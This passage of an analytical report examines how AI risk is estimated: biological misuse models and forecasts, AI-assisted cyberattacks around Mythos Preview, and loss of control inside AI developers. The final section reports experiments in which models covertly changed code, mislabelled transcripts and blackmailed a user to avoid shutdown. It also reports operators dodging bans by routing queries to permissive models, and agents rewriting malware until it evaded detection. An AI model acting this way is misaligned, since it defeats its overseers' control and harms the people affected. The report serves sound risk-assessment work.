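The three groups together would release a virus about 0.0081 times a year. Righetti estimates that a release has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%, or one in roughly 600 years. His sixth estimate is that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. For his published results, he ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing every quantity from a range. The median yearly risk was 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), and the median toll was 2,000 expected deaths a year (range 146 to 35,000).

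Biologists with PhDs account for about three quarters of this risk, although the other two groups outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

In the misuse formula, the number of people and their willingness determine *A*, the attempts per year. The chances of success in the laboratory, success outside it and an epidemic make up *p*. The death toll corresponds to *H*(1 − *m*), because Righetti takes it from natural pandemics, whose tolls already reflect whatever societies did to contain them.

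### Where each estimate comes from

The number of people is the best-supported estimate. Righetti uses American degree statistics to estimate how many working-age graduates could afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment, then scales the result to the world.

Success in the laboratory is much harder to estimate. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%, while the forecasters he surveyed disagreed by several orders of magnitude. He also made rough comparisons with error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

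The chance of success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that the number of people still working on an attack halves each time its duration doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He checked this estimate against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If it is roughly right, most would-be attackers give up well before a novice would normally succeed. A model would therefore have to speed up learning enough for novices to succeed within three to six months before it changed the total much.

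Practical obstacles to an attack include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent succeeded. To find upper and lower limits on the chance of success, Righetti looked at sophisticated robberies, most of which succeed, and plots against American presidents, which almost always fail.

The estimate of people's willingness to attack is the weakest. A search of past cases found about two science graduates in thirty years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or 0.01 per million people per year. Listed attempts to assassinate American presidents give a rate of about 0.1 per million. Righetti chose a rate between these for graduates and a higher one for biologists, who are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success.

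He estimates a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. He rounds this up from 16%, the product of a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because he relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker.

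### When a model passes a test

Righetti then supposes that a future model passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates satisfactory.

To represent this, he raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the willingness of the two larger groups, because more people may try something they expect to work. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year.

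Only the new figure for graduates comes directly from the trial. If willingness to try had stayed the same, Righetti's central estimates would give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase depends on his assumption that more people would try, which no laboratory trial could test. The planning test doesn't affect the calculation, because Righetti leaves the chance of overcoming practical obstacles at 26%. He assumes that the model's help roughly cancels out the lower natural ability of the people who now get that far.

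### What forecasters expect

Other estimates come from asking people directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The experts included heads of leading laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees may have been more worried than biologists in general.

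Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the July 2025 study, the median expert forecasts were:

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
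| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row included keeping the weights of leading models private and protecting the models against jailbreaks. Together with screening, they would remove about nine tenths of the increase. The experts thought that if developers and governments did all this, even a model that could teach half of all non-experts to make a virus would add little to the risk.

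The condition about virologists was met almost at once. The team and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025, though most participants had expected this after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later ran a survey about the laboratory trial, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that when people imagine a model getting a high test score, they also imagine a more dangerous world than the one that exists when a model actually gets that score.

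Forecasters in the later survey also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if half the novices succeeded. Parry and colleagues count accidents as well as attacks in these figures, so the estimates cover more than the risk from better-trained terrorists.

Righetti's model produces a similar result. Multiplying only graduates' and others' chance of laboratory success by five raises the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.33%. The risk only roughly doubles because most of it comes from trained biologists, whose chance of success stays the same. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Righetti also helped run the July 2025 study and used its results in his model.

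He asked six experts and five leading forecasters to review his estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% once AI passed the two tests, a little below his figures. They had read his draft first, which probably drew their answers towards his, but some of their individual ranges still did not overlap.

### A hypothetical example

These invented figures show how the factors interact. People make five serious attempts a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of success. A new model triples that chance. Governments then introduce DNA screening that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and after that the number of attempts doubles.

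| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| With the model | 5 | 0.6% | 0.030 |
| With the model and screening | 5 | 0.3% | 0.015 |
| The same, with twice the attempts | 10 | 0.3% | 0.030 |

The expected time between successful attacks falls from 100 years in the first row to about 33 in the second. Screening raises it to about 67, undoing three quarters of the increase in the rate of successful attacks, but a rise in the number of people who want to attack brings it back to about 33. The model is the same in the last three rows, so a capability test would give the same result in each.

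To find the marginal risk, the assessor has to assume the same screening with and without the model. Without the model, screening would halve the rate to 0.005 attacks a year. With screening and five attempts a year, the model therefore adds 0.010 attacks a year, compared with 0.020 without screening. If the model itself caused the doubling of attempts, for example by making an attack seem feasible, it adds 0.025, which is more than the 0.020 that an assessor who ignored both the screening and the extra attempts would have estimated.

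Righetti's simulations showed the same kind of interaction. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to attack, to one in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

### Why a small increase matters

In nearly all of these estimates, an epidemic in any given year remains very unlikely. Anthropic argues in its February 2026 report that even a modest increase in the risk should be a high priority, because the harm could be so large, robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and an attack might come without warning. The company quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion in total. If a similar pandemic cost as much, each 0.1 percentage point increase in its yearly probability would add an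 average of $16 billion a year in costs to the United States alone.

This argument gives a reason to reduce the probability but no estimate of it. For an estimate, Anthropic cites Righetti's report as preliminary analysis and describes its own models' contribution to the risk of known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

The company gives three reasons why its test results are hard to translate into estimates of real danger. It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and its testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

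Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial with Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and instead reported the results for the older Opus 4. It reserves such trials for weaker models, because it is unsure whether those need the stronger protections. Opus 4.6 was going to get those protections whatever a trial showed. But without a trial, the company had little direct evidence of how much its best model helped people, which is needed to estimate the remaining risk.

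### Scientists who evade the controls

Developers can also observe who tries to misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. A grant application linked to the platform proposed work at a military research institute to alter a mosquito-borne virus, affecting how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the related requests. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operators returned within days, and they built a system that sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

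Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, though the filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and in one the researcher asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports.

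Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent threat. The same research could help people develop vaccines and medicines. The scientists were breaking the company's regional rules, which gave them good reason to hide their location, so their secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

The cases are still a reason to consider people other than lone novices. These people already had training and colleagues, and some appeared to have access to the pathogens. They could also cause an epidemic by accident, which forecasters include in their estimates but Righetti does not.

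However, these cases cannot supply a base rate, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and can see only activity on its own service. Its records would not include a novice running an open-weight model on a home computer. When the company examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also points out that sophisticated actors conceal their purpose, so a count of users who openly declare a harmful aim would mostly include the less capable ones.

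### How the arithmetic can mislead

No known terrorist attack has caused an epidemic, so there is little history from which to estimate the yearly risk. Fifty years without such an attack would be statistically compatible with any constant yearly risk up to about 6%. Righetti's baseline is about forty times lower, based on judgement and comparisons with other kinds of violence. Waiting a decade for more data would not help much, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 98.5% if the true risk were 0.15% a year and still 90% if it were 1.05%.

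Public records also miss plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. About eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use the poison, over thirty times the public rate. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow this gap, but AI developers generally cannot.

An assessor can also go wrong by multiplying the success rates of separate steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a hundred is highly capable and has a 90% chance at each of two steps, while everyone else has a 1% chance at each. The average success rate across the population is then about 1.9% for each step. Multiplying these averages gives 0.036%, but the true rate for completing both steps is 0.82%, about 23 times as high, because the same few people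 tend to pass both. The effect was milder in the 2025 laboratory trial, where more novices finished all three core tasks than multiplying the separate success rates would predict.

Righetti tries to avoid the error by asking how likely people are to overcome the practical obstacles if they have already mastered the laboratory work. But he makes this adjustment by judgement, and his report gives inconsistent figures for people without PhDs. The text gives 50%, while the tables use 26% in some places and 33% in others. Using 50% would raise his baseline from 0.16% to 0.20%, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

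The upper end of the range for a figure such as 0.15% is 70 times the lower end, so the figure is much less exact than it looks. The uncertainty also grows with each step. The range in the reviewers' answers is about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

With ranges this wide, the choice of average also matters. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths is a median. A decision-maker who wants the expected harm, allowing for uncertainty about the inputs, needs the mean, which a few very bad possibilities can pull far above the median. If his results are roughly lognormal, as products of uncertain factors often are, the mean is about four times as high, so using the median in a cost-benefit calculation could considerably understate the danger.

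### The guesses inside a capability threshold

Even a developer that refuses to estimate these quantities has to guess at them when it sets a threshold. Justifying the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic set for its planning trial, instead of 1.5 or 10, requires a view about how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without AI, and how well a plan's score predicts success in a laboratory.

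Righetti's model can make such views explicit. If a 2.8-fold gain in planning scores meant a 2.8-fold gain in laboratory success for everyone without a PhD, which nobody has shown, the yearly risk under his central figures would be about 0.24% instead of 0.16%, or some 1,900 additional expected deaths a year. A critic could dispute the number of graduates, the willingness to attack or the link between plans and laboratory work, and recalculate. The uncertainty would matter to the decision only if some plausible inputs put the risk above the developer's limit and others put it below. In that case, the assessor would know which input most needed better evidence.

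The methods can also fail when used together. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could choose plausible inputs that produce one, and a threshold fixed in advance leaves less room for this. This is a reason to have people outside the company choose or check the inputs, and to keep the threshold as a trigger for the calculation.

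Guesses about attackers also affect what safeguards block. Anthropic designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it mostly did not block the work on venoms and toxins. The company concluded from such cases that a filter alone cannot separate legitimate from harmful research at this level. It now argues that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

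## Assessing cyber risk when attackers and defenders use the same models

An AI developer can ask a virologist for proof of an employer and a purpose, but such a check is less conclusive in cybersecurity. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to break in through it make nearly the same request, and a capable model gives both the same answer. The programmer then writes a patch to correct the software, while the criminal writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

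A higher score on a hacking test therefore doesn't show whether the risk will rise or fall. Better virology can also help defenders, for example through vaccines, but usually over months or years, whereas a software company can patch a newly found flaw within days. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets the model first and how soon patches reach the machines that need them.

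### The race between exploits and patches

Suppose a company publishes a patch, and the owners of the affected machines install it on half of the remaining ones every *h* days. If attackers have a working exploit after *t* days, the share of machines still exposed at that moment is

exposed share = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table gives three invented cases. Its last column adds up the exposure from then on, in days per machine.

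| Exploit arrives after | Half of the rest patched every | Exposed when it arrives | Later exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 25% | 3.6 days |
| 2 days | 10 days | 87% | 12.6 days |
| 2 days | 2 days | 50% | 1.4 days |

In the second case, AI has made attackers ten times faster and defenders have not changed. In the third, defenders also patch five times faster, but twice as many machines are exposed as in the first. This share depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so defenders have to speed up as much as attackers to keep it constant.

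The cases rank differently in the last column. An attacker who works through victims one at a time would do worst in the third case, because the number of exposed machines falls so quickly. An attacker who can strike everywhere at once would prefer the third case to the first. Automation makes this second kind of attacker more common, so the share of machines exposed on the first day matters more.

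The formula leaves out machines that nobody ever patches. If these make up 10% of the total, exposure in the third case starts at 55% and never falls below 10%. The formula also applies only once a patch exists. When attackers find a flaw before anyone else does, every machine is exposed until someone writes a patch. This is the main argument for giving defenders a new model first.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

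Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy institute brief, calls this differential access and urges governments to treat the model's abilities as a national security risk.

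The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests raised the upper bound on *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but did not show how much lower *p* would be against a bank with a good security team.

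The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical.

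Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. This delay uses up part of the defenders' head start. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days, a 30-day head start ends with 12.5% of machines still exposed if the patch is ready at once, but 33% if it takes two weeks to write.

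Anthropic publishes a running count of the open-source flaws its models have found. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
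| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled over five months, but the number without one nearly tripled. Some of this backlog is harmless, since the count includes minor flaws and misses some fixes that maintainers released quietly. But a flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, and many users may not have installed it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates before the November count, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

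In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing them before a patch is widely installed would help attackers. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the full description once the waiting period ends. Until then, they have to take much of the programme's benefit on trust.

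### How large the advance was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimates that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws entering public records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and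 raised four false alarms.

So the clearest advance was in the skill more useful to attackers. Defenders also benefit from it, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. But unlike attackers, defenders still have to write and install the patch.

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that on several tests both models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The absence of a catastrophe is still evidence about how attackers and defenders behave, but a few months could pass without one even if the yearly risk were considerable.

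On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had written that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

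Selected defenders had therefore had exclusive access to a Claude model of this class for nine weeks. That would have been long enough for a flaw found on the first day and patched two weeks later, since with a ten-day half-life only about 3% of machines would still have been exposed at the end. But more than six weeks into the programme, 94% of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch, so for most of them users had nothing to install. To judge whether nine weeks was long enough, an assessor would have learned more from the maintainers' backlog than from another test of the model.

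### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's September misuse report covers hacking with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, perhaps because of their safeguards and perhaps because weaker models were good enough.

Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far attackers get into their victims' systems). Its best examples of speed come from suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

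AI can help one person attack many targets. A French-speaking political activist, working alone, used it to track 42 targets connected with European politics and gained access to at least 14. The activist stole access keys from paying customers, so the AI was free to use and the traffic looked like the customers' own. Verifying customers' identities offers little protection against stolen keys.

A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have long relied on each new detection rule forcing attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. If the rebuilding is automatic, a defence that worked last month may be much less effective today, and an assessor who relies on last year's detection rates will set *p* too low.

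Attackers also look for new flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search of network equipment and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, though its hands-on intrusions were all in China.

These cases are much weaker evidence of uplift than a laboratory trial because they have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of the 42 targets the activist would have breached without AI. Anthropic's investigators believe that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Like the biological cases, the hacking cases are also only the most notable ones, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

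Anthropic also found that humans still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, and that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. The degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to severity. Most of the methods were familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws in unpatched equipment, but AI had reduced the labour they required.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since reported much the same, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November, the NCSC warned that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, as attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had observed.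 The automated attacks are easy to detect because they are noisy, but future tools may be stealthier.

Three weeks before that warning, the agency's account had suggested that defenders were keeping up. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to guess passwords or find forgotten keys without exploiting new flaws. A developer that tracked only new flaws would have missed the increase in attacks.

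The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI reported that since at least October, attackers had run largely automated campaigns against several critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It named no victims or culprits, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), while the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

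All of this is good evidence that *A*, the number of attempts, has risen. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the rise, because "marked" and "numerous" are not figures an assessor can put into a formula. It also provides little evidence about catastrophe, because the cases Anthropic describes involve espionage, theft and extortion rather than deaths or physical destruction.

### Modelling the whole attack

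Several groups have tried to connect test results with attacks of this kind. The security company Irregular gives a model tasks of increasing difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* defines a model's level as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. The company then compares that level with a threat model. An attack usually has several possible routes, each needing its own combination of skills, and an AI model is dangerous if it has all the skills for any one route.

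A model that can only write deceptive emails cannot run an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. If it also learns the basics of exploiting flaws and moving from one machine to another, the danger rises sharply, although its score on each skill may have improved only a little. An average across all skills would hide this increase in danger.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework based on what each stage of an attack costs the attacker. They looked for bottlenecks, meaning the stages that take the most time, money or expertise, because AI changes the risk most when it makes one of those cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has four stages:

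| Stage | Cost without AI | AI makes scouting 90% cheaper | AI makes exploits 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target | $2,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Developing an exploit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Moving through the network | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Removing the data | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $78,200 | $35,000 |

If the attacker expects to earn $40,000 on average, the attack is profitable only in the last column. Criminals would then start attacking targets they used to ignore, and *A* would rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. Anthropic observed in its cases that lower costs made previously marginal targets worth attacking.

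The method can also help defenders decide where to focus. Once exploits are cheap, moving through the network becomes the most expensive stage of an attack. A company that divided its network so thoroughly that this stage cost $65,000 would bring the total back to $80,000 without changing the model. The method is less useful for attackers who care less about cost. A state preparing for war may readily pay $80,000, so the calculation is little help in predicting how many attacks to expect from it.

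SaferAI, a French nonprofit, went further and estimated the harm in the nine cyberattack scenarios mentioned earlier. Its researchers divide each attack into steps. They then ask experts, and language models standing in for experts, how a model with a given benchmark score would change each factor in the risk, such as the number of attackers and the damage. A simulation draws repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

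A major advantage of such a model is that anyone can rerun it when a new AI system scores higher. But the link between the score and each factor is still a matter of opinion, and the 2025 biology trial showed how badly experts can misjudge that link. The result also depends on how the model treats defenders. In the patching example, exposure was 87% if defenders carried on as before and 50% if they adapted. If defenders did adapt, a model that kept the old patching rate would overstate exposure by about three quarters, while a model that assumed instant adaptation could miss the danger altogether.

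Forecasts of cyber risk are easier to check than forecasts of biological risk because cyberattacks are common. Insurers, police and security companies see thousands of them, so an assessor can compare a forecast with what happened a few months later and correct it. If a SaferAI scenario predicted that extortion attacks would double this winter and the number stayed flat, at least one of the scenario's inputs would be wrong.

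### Machines that nobody patches, and patches that break machines

The case for counting defenders is much weaker where defenders hardly update their systems. Hospitals, factories and water companies often run equipment for decades. They may be unable to switch it off for an update, or the manufacturer may have closed and left no one to supply one. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to weaknesses that AI can now uncover. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) expects a flood of patches for problems that have built up over decades.

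If owners take 200 days to patch half of their machines, 93% are still exposed when an exploit arrives after 20 days, and 99% when it arrives after two. Faster attacks therefore make almost no difference, and neither does a few weeks' head start for defenders. An assessor who knows that a model can exploit such equipment knows most of what determines whether attackers could get in. Someone who prefers to judge risk by worst-case capability alone could reasonably cite these systems in support, and failures in many of them could kill people.

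Even there, an owner can keep a pump controller off the internet, which makes it much harder to reach, however many flaws it has. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the designers had planted no flaws.

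Patching within hours has its own dangers, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a run of failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two American government agencies. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and the government saw no sign that attackers had caused them or that they were connected. The story reports that organisations are rushing to fix flaws found by AI and that this rush can cause failures too, but it does not trace any particular outage to an AI discovery.

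A company deciding whether to test a patch can weigh the risk of an outage from the patch against the risk of a breach during the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, which testing would prevent. The test is then worth $10,000 on average. If each day without the patch brings a 0.1% chance of a $5 million breach, a day's delay costs $5,000, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than two days. If AI makes a breach ten times as likely, that limit falls to just under five hours. When testing would take longer, the company does better to install the patch untested and accept some outages. Part of the harm from AI-assisted attacks will therefore be accidental outages caused by untested patches.

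The FBI advises organisations to let their systems cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. This is probably the only way to stop an intrusion that takes minutes, but a false alarm could disconnect a hospital ward. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a machine can move on to another victim, while a defender has to repair it. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

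### Is any cyberattack catastrophic enough?

As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic's August Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, apparently because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. This is defensible under the company's demanding definition. Victims can usually restore data and replace machines, so *m*, the share of harm that a response averts, is higher than for a pandemic. Most attackers also want money or secrets and have no interest in destroying the systems that provide them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

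The argument is weakest where many victims depend on the same software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's or an email provider's website. Maintainers fixed it, but if an attacker had found it first, the victims could not have relied on unaffected organisations for help. A recovery rate estimated from past attacks would have been far too optimistic, because almost all of those attacks hit one organisation or a few at a time.

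Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, one of its most important release decisions of the year, supports Mowshowitz's view that a developer has to deal with cyber risk anyway. He also worries more generally that a company that chooses a few core threats will neglect the rest. In addition, the August report covers events only up to 15 July, so even a full chapter on cyberattacks would have missed the increase that British and American agencies reported in the autumn.

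Cyberattacks could also add to the threats that Anthropic does include. A Russian-speaking criminal described in its September report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, saying he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. He failed, but a thief who obtained such a model's weights could run it without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

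## Assessing loss of control inside the organisations that run AI

A thief who runs a stolen model is still a human attacker, but in loss of control the adversary may be the model itself. The model's abilities and tendencies therefore seem to be the whole risk. This argument for assessing only the model is the hardest one to rebut.

Experiments give some support to the concern that organisations could lose control of the AI they run. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested leading models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations and described four kinds of failure: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coaching whistleblowers. In simulations a year earlier, some models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

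A model's tendencies vary with its circumstances. CSIS notes that a model may behave differently if it has a memory, tools or a role to play, or has reason to believe it is being tested. The organisation that runs the model decides most of these things, as well as who checks the model's work and what happens when someone finds a problem.

### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tries to account for both the model and the organisation. The misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that only the company's staff use. It considers eight pathways to catastrophe, from deliberately poor work on safety research to undermining decisions in major governments.

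Anthropic defines misalignment for single computations, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The definition excludes honest mistakes. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so the new threat model is narrower in this respect.

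The company then separates three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, where testing ought to reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic counts the unknown kinds only if they are severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways. The risk is the sum of three products:

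risk = Σ (probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm unmitigated)

Anthropic gives verbal ratings instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists; expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm low | Likely |

Testers can study the probability of loss of control by examining the model. The harm also depends on what access people have given the model, and how much of that harm goes unmitigated depends on whether the company would notice a problem and stop it. Anthropic spends about 26 pages on the models' covert abilities and likely misalignment, and another ten on whether it could limit the harm. An appendix describes the monitoring of internal use and the measures for blocking dangerous actions.

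An invented example shows how much the last factor matters, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Kind | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated | Risk | Risk with weaker monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the last column, weaker monitoring doubles the unmitigated share for two of the three kinds. The total rises by more than half, although the model has not changed.

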